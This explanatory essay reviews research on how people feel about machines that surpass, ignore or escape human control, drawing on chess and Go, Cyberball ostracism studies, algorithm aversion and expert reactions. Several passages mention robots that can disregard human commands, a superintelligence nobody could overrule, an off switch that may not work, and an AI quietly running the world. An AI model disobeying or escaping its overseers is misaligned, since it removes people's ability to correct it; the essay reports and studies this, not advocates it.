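The number theorist Ken Ono told Scientific American in June 2025 about a meeting where mathematicians tried to write problems that an OpenAI model couldn't solve. He watched the model solve one of his in about ten minutes, reasoning in a way he associated with scientists. "That's frightening," he said. Later that year he joined a start-up that builds AI for mathematics, much as Kasparov had turned to playing chess alongside computers.

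The mathematician Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medallist, sounded happier. In a post on X in late 2025, he said GPT-5 had taken about 20 seconds to prove a statement he needed. He thought mathematicians had entered a "brief but enjoyable era" in which AI speeds up their research but still needs them. He was enjoying himself even though he expected to become unnecessary, so enthusiasm now is poor evidence that someone will like what comes next.

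Andrej Karpathy, a programmer and founding member of OpenAI, wrote in December 2025 that he had never felt so far behind. He mostly worried that he was failing to make full use of the new tools. A programmer can feel behind because others are adapting faster, so this fear is partly about human rivals. Kwak, who studies computing, compares their own mix of unease and curiosity about AI coding assistants with the Go world's reaction.

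The AI company Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53. One programmer with 25 years' experience said an era was ending, because feeling competent at programming had been central to their job satisfaction. Another had expected to miss writing code but found that the results were the part they enjoyed. People who value being good at their work probably also have more to lose from superintelligence than people who value the results, who can welcome a machine that produces better ones.

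These people are not typical. Anthropic's staff build the system they described, and a famous mathematician has a secure reputation whatever machines do. Most of the statements also date from 2025, when the systems were weaker than they are now.

### Income, audience and power

The cases differ in how much people lost besides their rank.

| Who | Did they lose income? | Did people keep an audience? | Did the machine hold power over them? |
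|---|---|---|---|
| Kasparov | No; he stayed champion until 2000 | Yes | No |
| Lee | He gave up tournament income by retiring | Yes | No |
| Other Go professionals | Unclear | Yes | No, but they have to study it to stay competitive |
| Mathematicians | Little sign of it so far | Partly; mathematicians also want to understand a proof | No, though funders could rely on it |
| Programmers | Unclear, and probably worse for beginners | Hardly; customers want software that works | No, though employers can use it to decide whom they need |

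Money can't explain Lee's reaction. He earned 9.8 billion won (about 8.4 million dollars) in prizes over his career, and another 200 million won for a farewell match against a Korean program, according to HanCinema's *Go Champion Lee Se-dol Loses 2:1 Against Korean AI*. The defeat also made him famous outside East Asia. His case is good evidence that a machine's superiority can distress someone who is financially secure and in no danger from the machine. But Lee is one unusual person, and his brother, also a professional, was shocked by the same match and kept playing.

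Other occupations may not have the kind of audience that protects chess players. People watch chess to see humans compete, so tournaments ban computer assistance and the players keep their place. Programmers can't easily protect their work with a similar ban, because few customers would pay extra for software that a human had struggled to write. If programmers' work disappears, comparisons with chess will have been too optimistic.

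### Losing a game and living under a ruler

AlphaGo had no power over Lee. A DeepMind engineer had to place its stones for it. Lee chose to play, could resign any game, and was free to leave Go. Kasparov kept playing for years after IBM retired the machine that beat him. Someone living under a superintelligence that can't be overruled would have none of these options.

Humans also ran the world in which the games took place. Chess still has human champions because officials can keep computers out of tournaments. The players' success in living with inferior rank therefore depended partly on people having control, which they would lack under a machine ruler. The history of chess and Go is reasonable evidence of how people would react to machines that surpass them but obey them, at least in one activity at a time. It is very weak evidence of how they would react to a kind machine ruler, and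 weaker still for a hostile one.

Unlike AlphaGo, even an obedient superintelligence would outdo people at the teaching, writing and game design that Lee turned to after Go. But a champion may feel a machine's superiority far more than most people would. Lee had built his life around Go and had been the best in the world at it, while nearly everyone else already lives with knowing that thousands of people are better at what they do.

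## Does it hurt to be ignored or slighted by a machine?

Kasparov and Lee lost to machines that responded to every move they made. An indifferent superintelligence would ignore people, and experiments suggest that this could hurt too. People who are left out of a simple computer game feel worse within minutes, even if they know that only a computer is excluding them. But people are less likely to reject an unfair offer from a computer than the same offer from a person.

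### Cyberball and the four needs

Psychologists call being ignored and excluded by others "ostracism". *Ostracism* (Williams, 2007), a review of the research, quotes the psychologist William James on the subject. James thought that if everyone we met acted as though we didn't exist, we would soon feel such rage and despair that torture would be a relief, since it would at least show that we weren't "unworthy of attention at all". If he was right, some people might find a hostile ruler easier to bear than an indifferent superior.

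Kipling Williams, who wrote the review, helped develop Cyberball, the most common laboratory test of ostracism. A participant plays catch on a computer with two or three other players, who are supposedly real people on the internet but are actually controlled by a program. The researchers tell participants that the game is just practice in mental visualisation and that it doesn't matter who catches the ball. The program throws the ball to some participants as often as to anyone else. Others get it once or twice at the start and then watch the rest of the game, which usually lasts 30 to 50 throws.

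*Cyberostracism* (2000) introduced an online ball-tossing game, which 1,486 people from 62 countries played. The less often they got the ball, the worse they felt.

According to Williams, ostracism threatens four needs:

- Belonging, because the others have cut the person off.
- Self-esteem, because the person may wonder what they did wrong.
- Control, because nothing they do gets them the ball. (People want a sense of control in many other situations too.)
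- Meaningful existence, because the game would go on in the same way if they weren't there.

Williams also distinguishes three stages in how people respond to ostracism. It hurts immediately, whatever the reason for it. People then think about why it happened and try to recover. If it continues for months or years, they may give up and become helpless and depressed. Williams suggests that the first reaction evolved because our ancestors could die if their group excluded them, so a false alarm did much less harm than a missed warning. If so, a machine could set off the reaction even when being ignored by it poses no danger.

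*The Ordinal Effects of Ostracism* (Hartgerink, van Beest and colleagues, 2015) combined 120 Cyberball studies, with 11,869 participants in total. On the first thing researchers measured after the game, ostracised players did worse than included ones by an average of 1.36 standard deviations, so a randomly chosen ostracised player would do worse than a randomly chosen included player about 83% of the time. By the last measure, taken about five minutes after the game on average, the difference had shrunk to about 0.73 standard deviations.

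The first figure is much larger than the effect of losing word puzzles to an AI, but the two aren't quite comparable, because researchers usually ask players whether they felt accepted or in control during the game. Someone who hardly ever got the ball can truthfully answer no without being very upset.

### When people know it's a computer

Zadro, Williams and Richardson (2004), in *How low can you go?*, tried to make ostracism so trivial that it would stop hurting. Their first study led some participants to believe they were playing against a computer and others to believe they were playing against people. Ostracism reduced satisfaction of all four needs by similar amounts in both groups.

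Hartgerink and colleagues' data include 62 participants from this study and show an ostracism effect of 1.63 standard deviations. The study varied only ostracism and the type of opponent, and the type of opponent changed that effect by just 0.11.

The second study, with 77 participants, also varied whether the other players, human or computer, were supposedly following a script. Ostracism hurt about as much when they were, although participants had even less reason to take offence at a player who wasn't choosing to reject them. Hartgerink and colleagues estimated the effect at 1.75 standard deviations.

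These studies were too small to show that exclusion by a computer hurts as much as exclusion by a person. The first divided 62 people among four groups, so its result is compatible with a real difference of about one standard deviation. Later research has helped. In *Social pain by non-social agents*, Jauch, Rudert and Greifeneder (2022) describe earlier experiments as showing that exclusion by computers threatens people's needs about as much as exclusion by humans.

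Rubo and Munsch (2024), in *Social stress in an interaction with artificial agents in virtual reality*, found a weaker reaction. They had 80 participants play catch with two lifelike figures and, unlike most researchers, didn't pretend that people were controlling the figures. Each participant played one round in which the figures included them and another in which the figures stopped throwing to them after the first ten throws. Exclusion made people moderately more stressed and worsened their mood, but it didn't change their heart rate, their pupils or how much they looked at the figures' heads.

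Rubo and Munsch question whether Cyberball is a good model of real ostracism. But studies in which participants believed they were playing with humans have also had mixed results on heart rate and stress hormones, so the missing bodily signs don't show that people mind being ignored by a machine less than by a person.

Being ignored by a machine apparently hurts only if the machine seems like some kind of player. Williams describes an experiment that removed the human features from a game like Cyberball and didn't ask participants to picture the scene. Exclusion distressed only participants who imagined, unprompted, that something in the game was acting on purpose.

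### Left out by a lamp

In *Excluded by Robots*, Erel, Cohen and colleagues (2021) sat 36 young adults at a table with two robots, one resembling a desk lamp and the other a small ball that rolled on a dome. A magnet under the table moved a real ball between the players, while the robots turned towards the participant and each other as if throwing it. Out of 39 throws, a third of the participants received 4, a third received 13 and the rest received 29.

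Eleven of the twelve people who received only 4 throws described feeling excluded. One called himself "meaningless", and another wondered whether she had done something wrong. Several were surprised by their reaction because they knew the throws came from machines. The group reported a weaker sense of belonging, control and meaningful existence than people who received 13 throws.

Their self-esteem was not reliably lower. This would fit the finding that people take losing a job to a robot less personally than losing it to a human, but with twelve people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate drop. Nobody played with two humans, so it is also unclear whether being ignored by humans would have hurt more. An animator had designed the robots' movements to look social, so a computer server that silently ignored someone might not have the same effect.

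### Unfair offers

The ultimatum game tests how people react to a slight rather than to being ignored. One player, the proposer, suggests how to divide ten dollars, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, neither player gets anything.

Suppose the proposer keeps eight dollars and offers two. Many people reject such offers, although a responder who cared only about money would accept. They give up two dollars to deprive the proposer of eight, which makes sense if they feel insulted and want to punish the person responsible.

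In 1995, Sally Blount asked people the smallest share of ten dollars they would accept. When the other player chose the split and stood to gain from it, the average answer was about $2.90. When a computer chose the split at random, the average fell to about $1.20. A typical participant would reject two dollars from a self-interested person but accept it from a computer. Another person received the rest in both cases, so people weren't simply objecting to someone else getting more.

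Alan Sanfey and colleagues found a similar difference in 2003, when 19 people played the game in a brain scanner. Participants rejected offers of one or two dollars more often when they thought a person, rather than a computer, had made them. Unfair offers from people also produced more activity in the anterior insula, a region associated with disgust and other negative feelings. This experiment is harder to interpret than Blount's, because rejecting a computer's offer doesn't deprive anyone else of money. People may have been just as annoyed with the computer but seen no point in punishing it.

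### Does an insult need someone who means it?

One explanation would fit both sets of results. Being left out may hurt before people have time to think, so it hardly matters who or what is responsible. But people may feel insulted only if they believe that someone meant to treat them badly, and most people don't believe this of a simple computer.

*Real-life prosocial behavior decreases after being socially excluded by avatars, not agents* (Kothgassner, Griesinger and colleagues, 2017) provides some support for the idea that exclusion by a machine may hurt without leaving resentment. In an experiment with 45 students, those excluded by figures under human control became less helpful in real life afterwards, while those excluded by computer-controlled figures did not.

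Other evidence counts against the explanation. Jauch and colleagues found that people punish a computer for excluding them, which is odd if they don't hold it responsible. Hartgerink and colleagues also tested the idea that the first reaction to ostracism is automatic, using 52 studies that varied something else as well, such as who the other players were. These other factors changed the immediate effect of ostracism by an average of 0.46 standard deviations, although publication bias may have inflated that figure. They didn't matter more later on, although Williams's theory predicts that they should. Hartgerink and colleagues, who include Williams himself, call support for this part of the theory "tenuous".

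The two games also measure different things. Cyberball studies mostly measure how people say they feel, whereas the ultimatum game measures whether they will give up money to punish someone. People might feel as bad about a computer's unfair offer as about a person's and still take the money. But Mascha van 't Wout and colleagues found in 2006 that unfair offers raised participants' skin conductance, a sign of emotional arousal, only when they came from people.

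A better experiment would have the same people play both games, with humans and with computers, and ask how they felt after each. If people feel insulted only by intentional acts, a computer's unfair offer should hurt less than a person's, while exclusion should hurt about the same from either. If people just don't bother to punish computers, a computer's unfair offer should hurt as much as a person's, even though people accept it more often.

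### Machines that seem to have intentions

Blount's computer picked numbers at random, so nobody could reasonably think it meant to insult them. People are much more likely to see an intent to insult in an AI that understands what they say and gives reasons for what it does. If insults depend on perceived intentions, results from the ultimatum game will probably understate how much people would resent unfair treatment by a superintelligence. They might resent it as much as unfair treatment by a person, whether or not the machine had intentions.

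Who people blame matters too. Someone who thinks a bank told its AI to refuse her a loan can be angry with the bank. If a superintelligence refused her the loan in pursuit of its own objectives, she could be angry only with the superintelligence.

It is less clear that an indifferent superior would hurt people as Cyberball does. Ostracised players watch the others throw the ball to each other, so they know that they in particular are missing out. *Robotic ostracism and children*, the research institute ITI/LARSyS's account of a study, gives the everyday example of a voice assistant that always understands a child's friends but not the child's own accent. The child may feel excluded although nobody intended it. A superintelligence that ignored everyone equally would be more like the weather, which doesn't generally make people feel ostracised. People might mind being ignored by a superintelligence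 more, though, if they knew it could understand them perfectly well.

### Irrelevance over a lifetime

The historian Yuval Noah Harari worries about much longer-lasting neglect. In *21 Lessons for the 21st Century* (2018), he suggests that people may revolt against an economic elite that no longer needs them, and may well lose. "It is much harder to struggle against irrelevance than against exploitation," he writes.

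Workers exploited by a factory owner still have bargaining power, because the owner needs them and they can strike. If machines do the work, a strike achieves nothing. By this reasoning, people could resist Samuel Butler's machines, which depended on humans for feeding and repair, more easily than a superintelligence that needed nobody.

A study of Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory closed around 1930, gives Harari some support. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel found that most of the unemployed villagers became resigned rather than rebellious. They had far more free time, yet they borrowed fewer library books and were less active in politics. But the villagers were also very poor, which could explain much of their apathy.

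Retired people show that economic irrelevance doesn't have to mean political irrelevance, at least while elected humans are in charge. Employers in rich democracies don't need them, but politicians give them a great deal of attention because they vote. Harari also claims that irrelevance is harder to resist than exploitation, but it might still be more pleasant.

Research on "mattering" deals more directly with how irrelevance feels. Morris Rosenberg and Claire McCullough introduced the term in 1981 for the feeling that other people notice us, care what happens to us and depend on us. They found that teenagers who felt they mattered little to their parents tended to have lower self-esteem and more symptoms of depression. Tara Gruenewald and colleagues followed nearly 1,200 Americans in their seventies for seven years, and reported in 2007 that those who rarely or never felt useful to others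 were more likely to become disabled or die. Depression and illness can themselves make people feel that they don't matter, so neither study shows how much harm the feeling does.

A few minutes of Cyberball cannot show how people would live beside a superior machine that is indifferent to them. Players know that the game will soon end and that they can then go back to people who know them. Hartgerink and colleagues point out that studying the effects of months or years of ostracism in a laboratory would be impractical and unethical. Jauch (2022) writes in *And yet it Hurts* that even among humans, the reasons long-term exclusion is so harmful are largely unexplored.

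The research on mattering is about parents, friends and others close to us, and an indifferent superintelligence wouldn't necessarily take them away. Most people already live happily enough without the attention of presidents or billionaires. NoCamels, an Israeli news site, describes an experiment in which people whom robots had left out later chose to sit right next to a human interviewer, while those who had received a fair share of the throws sat across from her. People who felt ignored by a superintelligence might also turn to each other.

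An obedient superintelligence could be a greater threat to people's sense of mattering to others than one that ignored them. If it gave better advice, care and company than any human, people would depend on each other less, even though it paid attention to all of them.

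## Why does losing control weigh so heavily, and what do people do about it?

People seem to mind losing control of machines mostly because they expect an uncontrolled machine to harm them, but they also value feeling in control for its own sake. When they feel less in control, many are content with a small say in what happens, or with the belief that someone else is in control.

Being left out of Cyberball threatens four needs, including a sense of control, which also matters outside games. Around 1970, the psychologists David Glass and Jerome Singer played volunteers loud, unpredictable bursts of noise. They gave some volunteers a button that would stop the noise, but asked them not to press it unless they had to. Most never pressed it, yet the group with the button later persisted longer with unsolvable puzzles and made fewer proofreading mistakes than people who had heard the same noise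 without one.

Both groups heard the same noise, so the benefit came from believing they could stop it. An off switch might similarly reassure people who live with a superintelligence, even if nobody ever used it. But a switch that didn't work would reassure them just as well until somebody tried it.

### Robots that can disobey

Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017), in *Can we control it?*, tested how people react to robots that could refuse an order. They showed people in the United States a video of robots performing various tasks. They told some participants that the robots were autonomous and could disregard human commands, and told the others that the robots could only follow commands.

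Participants who thought the robots could disobey saw robots in general as a greater threat, both to jobs, resources and safety (realistic threat) and to human distinctiveness (identity threat). They also had more negative attitudes towards robots and were more opposed to robotics research.

The researchers then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate factor. Both kinds of threat helped explain why autonomy made people more hostile to robots, but realistic threat was often the stronger link. This suggests that people who want robots to obey mainly want to be safe from them. If so, a kind ruler would trouble them much less than a hostile one. The mediation result is less certain than the rest of the experiment, though, because the researchers varied whether the robots could disobey but only measured how threatened people felt.

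Autonomy in machines probably increases identity threat because people see making one's own choices as a human trait. *Our tools redefine what it means to be us*, by Weifeng Xu, Li and colleagues, reports three experiments with 920 participants in which seeing agency in robots made people consider agency less important to being human. This resembles the "AI effect" that Santoro and Monin found. It also makes reactions to the robot video harder to interpret. A robot that ignores orders takes away some human control and shares an ability that people thought was theirs, and viewers could object to either.

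Stein, Liebold and Ohler (2019), in *Stay back, clever thing!*, measured the two concerns separately. They invited 125 people to a laboratory to meet a virtual reality character they believed was a fully autonomous system for assessing their personality. Participants' sense of control over the situation and their attitudes to human uniqueness both predicted how threatened they felt. Those who felt more threatened were more averse to the system.

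This test is more realistic in one respect, because the machine was apparently judging the participants themselves. But the evidence is correlational. Anxiety might make a person feel both less in control and more threatened, without either feeling causing the other.

### An assistant that switches itself on

A robot that can ignore commands sounds dangerous, so it helps to know how people react to a more innocent kind of autonomy. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which they told 2,702 American adults about Corion, an imaginary assistant that does calculations and summarises information. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to cherry-pick results afterwards.

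In the autonomous version, Corion can turn itself on at any time. One day a cool breeze prompts it to give up its calculations and read about wind and heat. In the version without autonomy, Corion stays off until someone needs a sum done. The researchers also varied whether Corion was sentient, meaning able to sense and feel. The sentient Corion greatly enjoys the breeze.

Participants then rated AI in general, including whether it might harm future generations. The table shows how much each description changed perceived harm, in standard deviations. The autonomy figures for the last two experiments were converted from the published test statistics.

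| Experiment | Participants | Effect of autonomy | Effect of sentience |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | 0.28 | Not varied |
| 2 | 256 | Not varied | 0.32 |
| 3 | 741 | 0.24 | No reliable effect |
| 4 | 1,451 | 0.11 | No reliable effect |

Autonomy slightly increased perceived harm in every experiment. In the first, it added about half a point on a seven-point scale. If you picked one reader of each version at random, the one who had read about the autonomous Corion would see more harm in AI about 58% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. In the largest experiment, that figure was about 53%.

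Autonomy may matter more than sentience, even though sentience had just as large an effect in the second experiment. People who read about the sentient Corion also rated it as much more autonomous, by about 37 points out of 100, although the description was about its feelings. In the later experiments, where people learned separately whether Corion was autonomous, sentience no longer made a reliable difference to perceived harm. People may therefore find a feeling machine threatening mainly because they assume it will also act on its own.

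Autonomy didn't reliably affect support for bans on advanced AI, even though people who saw more harm in AI were also more likely to favour bans. In the first experiment, perceived harm and support for bans had a correlation of 0.51. Even if this correlation arises entirely because perceived harm increases support for bans, a rise of 0.28 standard deviations in perceived harm would increase support by only about 0.14 standard deviations. The estimated effect was 0.12, too small to distinguish from zero with 254 people. So a short story about one assistant doesn't change people's policy views much, but people who fear uncontrolled AI may still support bans because of that fear.

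Autonomy also made people more sympathetic to AI. In the first experiment, it increased agreement with statements, such as that AIs deserve respect, by 0.44 standard deviations, more than it increased perceived harm. This may be partly because Corion seemed harmless, and because participants had read that its boss blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime. The experiments show that people find autonomy slightly threatening by itself, but not how threatening they would find it in a machine with real power, such as a superintelligence that nobody could overrule.

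### Hazards that people dread

Research on everyday dangers helps explain why people might fear uncontrolled AI so much. Paul Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987) reviews studies in which people rated how risky various activities and technologies were, along with qualities such as how new or voluntary they were. Factor analysis sorted most of these qualities into two groups.

Slovic called one group "dread risk", which covers hazards that people see as uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal, involuntary and unfair in who they endanger. The other group, "unknown risk", covers hazards that are new, hard to observe and poorly understood. The more dread a hazard inspired, the riskier people thought it was and the more strictly they wanted governments to regulate it.

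Nuclear power is the usual example. Members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, ranked it as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while a group of risk experts ranked it twentieth, below bicycles and swimming. The experts' ratings closely followed each hazard's annual deaths. Ordinary people could estimate those deaths fairly well when asked, but their ratings of risk depended much more on dread.

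Superintelligence would probably score high on both dread and unfamiliarity. Slovic's research therefore predicts that many people will rate it as very risky even if they think a catastrophe is unlikely. Unlike nuclear power, superintelligence has no annual death count to compare their ratings with.

It is hard to tell how much of the dread comes from lack of control, because the hazards people can't control also tend to be the ones that could kill thousands at once. Nieman Reports' *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception* comes closer to separating the two with the example that people are more afraid of another driver using a phone than of using one while driving themselves. Both could cause the same crash. But most drivers believe they are better than average, so they may think their own phone call is safer.

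### Settling for a little control

People will often give up most of their control over a decision if they can keep some of it. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) starts from the finding that people tend to abandon a statistical formula once they have seen it make mistakes, even if they have also seen it beat a human forecaster. This tendency, called "algorithm aversion", is puzzling because such formulas usually predict things like exam results and criminal reoffending better than people do.

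In the first study, 288 people predicted how 20 real high-school students had ranked on a maths test, and could earn up to $5 for accuracy. They could use a statistical model, whose forecasts they knew were off by 17.5 percentile points on average. Some had to use either all of the model's forecasts unchanged or none of them. Others could adjust each forecast by up to 10 points, or overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts.

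About a third of people chose a model's forecasts over their own guesses when they couldn't change the forecasts, but about three-quarters did when they could make limited changes. This also improved their predictions, because even the adjusted forecasts were usually better than their own guesses.

Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people wanted some control over the forecasts, but not necessarily more of it. In the second study, people were about as willing to use the model when they could make only tiny adjustments as when they could make larger ones. In the third, people who could adjust the forecasts were more satisfied with the process and more likely to believe that the model forecast better than they did.

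These results are more convincing than most questionnaire answers because people lost money by making bad choices. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) also lists a desire for agency among the causes of algorithm aversion. But the participants may have wanted accuracy more than control. Someone who knows that a model makes large mistakes may reasonably hope to catch the worst of them.

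In a supplementary study, people who could use another participant's forecasts also preferred to be able to modify them. People seem to dislike handing a decision over completely, whether to a machine or another person.

For superintelligence, this is only partly reassuring. People might accept a very capable machine if they could still correct it, which is good news for anyone trying to build one that stays correctable. But they might also accept a machine that let them adjust unimportant details while it decided everything else. They would then resemble the people in Tegmark's Protector God scenario, who feel in charge of a world that an AI runs. In addition, participants in the forecasting studies were giving up control over only a few dollars, and they might want more say over their children's schooling or a declaration of war.

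### Looking for order elsewhere

Other people respond to a loss of control over their lives by wanting a stricter order around them, which makes the world seem predictable. Psychologists call this compensatory control. Aaron Kay and colleagues proposed the theory in 2008, with belief in a controlling God and support for government as their main examples. A hierarchy can also make the world seem predictable, because everyone in it knows who gives the orders.

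Liying Xu, Zhao and colleagues, in *Perceived Robot Threat Enhances Preference for Hierarchy*, applied this theory to machines. They proposed a chain with three steps:

1. People see robots as a threat.
2. They feel less in control of their own lives.
3. They come to prefer stricter hierarchies among humans.

*As robots threaten our jobs and identity, people seek comfort in unequal* (Dolan, 2026) describes in detail three studies that tested the chain with 1,128 participants, all in China.

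In the first study, 270 people read one of two news articles, one describing how robots might take over human jobs and the other dismissing robots as a fad. Those who read the threatening article reported less control over their lives, and people who felt less control had a stronger preference for hierarchy. This fits the chain, but the researchers only measured the sense of control, so something else could have caused both the loss of control and the preference.

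The second study therefore changed people's sense of control directly. After reading one of the articles, half of the 400 participants wrote about a time when they had been in control, and the rest wrote about an everyday routine. The threatening article increased the preference for hierarchy only among those who had written about their routine. Remembering being in control apparently removed people's need to look for order elsewhere.

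In the third study, 458 people watched robots either skilfully moving boxes, opening doors and holding conversations, or struggling with the same tasks. They then read an essay that described society as either orderly, with laws well prepared for the ethical problems of AI, or disordered, without adequate laws. Watching the skilful robots made people prefer stricter hierarchies only if they had read about the disordered society.

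The second study is the most persuasive because it comes closest to testing the middle step. But remembering a success may also make people feel competent or proud, so the exercise could have protected their sense of status as well as their sense of control. The third study is more ambiguous because an essay about laws that can handle AI may simply make robots seem less dangerous, leaving readers with nothing to compensate for.

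Feng Yu, one of the researchers, concludes from the third study that countries need stable and reliable governance of robots. They may well need it, but this study can't show that. The essays were fictional, so readers felt calmer because of what they believed about the law. Reassuring people about AI regulation that doesn't work could have the same effect.

Yu also notes that participants may have confused robots with AI, and that the results might differ in more egalitarian countries because Chinese culture is relatively accepting of unequal hierarchies. When Suzanne Hoogeveen and colleagues repeated one of the broader theory's best-known experiments in 2018, with 829 people in the Netherlands and the United States, recalling a lack of control did not increase belief in a controlling God. That doesn't refute the studies about hierarchy, but it is a reason for independent researchers to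 repeat them, preferably outside China.

Threats other than robots may also work this way. *When Fear Breeds Division* (2025) describes studies in which people who felt more threatened, for example by nuclear contamination, were more negative towards people who disagreed with them. A lower sense of personal control helped to explain the link. If people feel that they can't do anything about AI, it may have much the same psychological effects as pollution or war.

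If the results hold up, people who fear ending up below machines may come to favour more hierarchy among humans. The theory might even predict that some people would welcome a benevolent machine ruler, since it would provide a great deal of order. But the participants rated only hierarchies among people, not ones with a machine at the top.

### Less generous, or less prejudiced?

A machine that threatens everyone could make people either close ranks or turn on each other, and psychologists have found signs of both.

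*Perceived Robot Threats Reduce Pro-Social Tendencies* (Xu, Zhang and Yu, 2025) presents eight studies of whether people who feel threatened by robots become less helpful. The largest used a 2017 survey of 27,901 people in 28 European countries. People who saw robots as more threatening tended to live in countries where people give less to charity and help strangers less, with a correlation of about −0.13.

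This is weak evidence. The generosity measure describes each country, so it doesn't show whether the people who feared robots were less generous. Wealth also explains much of the link, because people in richer countries give more and are slightly less afraid of robots. The correlations in the paper imply that between equally rich countries the figure would be only about −0.05.

The experiments are more informative. The researchers used videos, writing exercises or mock news pages to make robots seem more or less threatening. People who felt more threatened said they were less willing to help others. In the last experiment, with 161 participants, the threat also reduced actual helping, in the form of letters of encouragement to people in need. But in another experiment, with 400 participants, the threat made people less helpful only towards people outside their own group.

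*The influence of perceived robot threat on workplace objectification* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) links the same threat to treating people at work more like tools. People who worry that a machine will replace them may start to judge their colleagues by how useful they are, as they would judge a machine.

Joshua Conrad Jackson, Noah Castelo and Kurt Gray reached a more cheerful conclusion in *Could a rising robot workforce make humans less prejudiced?* (2020), which reports six studies with 3,312 participants. Reminding people of the growing number of robot workers made them less prejudiced towards other races and religions. They became more willing to accept outsiders as leaders or family members, and in a simulated economy they paid outsiders and members of their own group more equally. Jackson and colleagues explain this by "panhumanism", the sense that all humans belong to one group,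 which grows stronger when robots make the differences between people seem smaller.

The two sets of results are hard to reconcile because Xu, Zhang and Yu adapted their mock news pages from Jackson and colleagues' materials. The researchers may have measured different things. A person can believe that foreigners are fully human and deserve equal pay, and still be too worried to write letters to them.

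Whether robots unite or divide people may also depend on what people think robots will take from them. If robots make everyone notice what humans have in common, old divisions may seem petty. If people think robots will leave fewer jobs, outsiders become rivals for those that remain. Monica Gamez-Djokic and Adam Waytz found in 2020 that people who worried more about automation also viewed immigrants more negatively, which fits the second case. By this reasoning, a superintelligence that outranked everyone but left them well off would be more likely to unite people than one that made them compete for scarce work.

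In several of the experiments on generosity, the link was collective anxiety, and in Jackson and colleagues' work it was a shared human identity. Neither explanation relies on a sense of control, so compensatory control is only one of several ways people respond to machines they find threatening.

### Control or status?

The evidence supports loss of control more strongly than loss of status as an explanation of what people choose and demand. It is less clear that losing control feels worse than losing status.

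Losing to a machine had a larger effect on status threat in Grundke's experiments than reading about an autonomous assistant had on perceived harm. The two effects aren't directly comparable, because Grundke's participants had just lost in person and answered questions about their own standing. Still, the results are no reason to think that losing status hurts less than losing control.

People who lost to a machine were at least as willing to work with it again, and chess and Go players kept playing after programs overtook them. But most people refused a statistical model that could have earned them money when they couldn't adjust its forecasts, and people who watched robots that could disobey became more opposed to robotics research. Grundke similarly concludes from a wider set of studies that people seem willing to put up with some aversion to machines with humanlike minds, as long as the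 machines are useful and not fully autonomous.

Other researchers give more weight to human distinctiveness. In *After confronting one uncanny valley, another awaits*, Stein and MacDorman discuss the unease people feel at machines that think or feel too much like humans. They call it an "uncanny valley of mind", after the idea that robots become creepy when they look almost human. They think people may feel threatened by losing a unique place in the hierarchy of beings. This threat probably explains some reactions that the fear of losing control can't, such as dismay at a computer that writes good poetry on request.

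In *AI-Mediated Self*, Mun and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on how people's sense of self changes when they use AI. They found 72 works that raised concerns about agency and autonomy and 62 that raised concerns about identity and authorship. The counts are close, but they measure what researchers chose to write about, not how strongly anyone feels.

The best way to settle the matter would be to vary a robot's ability and its obedience in the same experiment. Złotowski and colleagues varied only obedience, and the earlier experiment with the android and NAO varied only ability. If status matters more, people should prefer a mediocre robot that can ignore orders to a brilliant one that always follows them. The existing results suggest most would choose the brilliant one. The researchers would also have to convince people that the disobedient robot was harmless, since much of the apparent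 desire for control seems to be a desire for safety.

We also can't predict how people will behave when a machine orders them about just from knowing that they dislike it. Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?* describes an experiment in which people were less willing to take advice from a robot when it acted as an authority than as a peer. Shane Saunderson, one of the researchers, suggests that people didn't accept the robot as a legitimate authority, partly because they felt they had little in common with it.

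But in *Autonomy, Embodiment, and Obedience to Robots*, Geiskkovitch, Seo and Young found that about half of their participants kept doing a tedious task when a robot told them to, even after saying they wanted to stop. The researchers detected no difference in obedience between a robot that seemed autonomous and one that a person seemed to be operating by remote control.

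## Do these feelings drive what AI experts say, and would that discredit them?

Some AI experts say they hate the prospect of machines surpassing humanity. There is little evidence that this feeling produces their warnings, and the warnings could be correct even if it did. Some experts who welcome machine successors make much the same prediction, so people can evidently reach it without hurt pride.

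### Hofstadter and Hinton

Douglas Hofstadter is the clearest case of an expert who fears being outranked. He was already frightened at the Google meeting Melanie Mitchell describes, and by June 2023 his fear had grown much stronger. In a podcast interview transcribed in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, he said the latest systems made him feel "diminished" and "extremely inferior" because they knew so much more than he did and worked so much faster. He expected them to eclipse humanity soon. It almost seemed to him that humans deserved this, since they constantly forget things and contradict themselves. The prospect depressed him, and he thought about it every day.

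Hofstadter thought it conceivable that AI would destroy humanity, but he was also horrified by the prospect of people surviving as "a very small phenomenon" beside something they understand no better than cockroaches understand people. He also said that a handover lasting hundreds of years might be okay, which suggests that the speed of the change troubled him as well as humanity's loss of rank, although he wouldn't have lived to see such a slow handover.

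Hofstadter's distress seems to have followed his change of mind rather than caused it. For decades he had thought that machines were hundreds of years from anything like a human mind, and he had criticised earlier language models. Then programs beat champions at chess and Go, learned to translate, and began to answer difficult questions. If he had been reasoning from his feelings, he would more likely have stayed a sceptic, which is the reaction Turing described in his "heads in the sand" objection. Hofstadter's distress may still have affected how soon he expected to be eclipsed. He was torn between five years and twenty, and admitted he had no way of knowing.

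Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, is a less clear case. In a June 2025 podcast interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), he said that anyone who wants to know what life is like when you're not the apex intelligence should "ask a chicken". He was explaining that humans couldn't stop a superintelligence that wanted to get rid of them. The remark sounds like it's about rank, but a chicken's main problem is that people kill and eat it. Hinton also compared today's AI to a tiger cub, and for that comparison he told listeners to forget about intelligence and think about physical strength.

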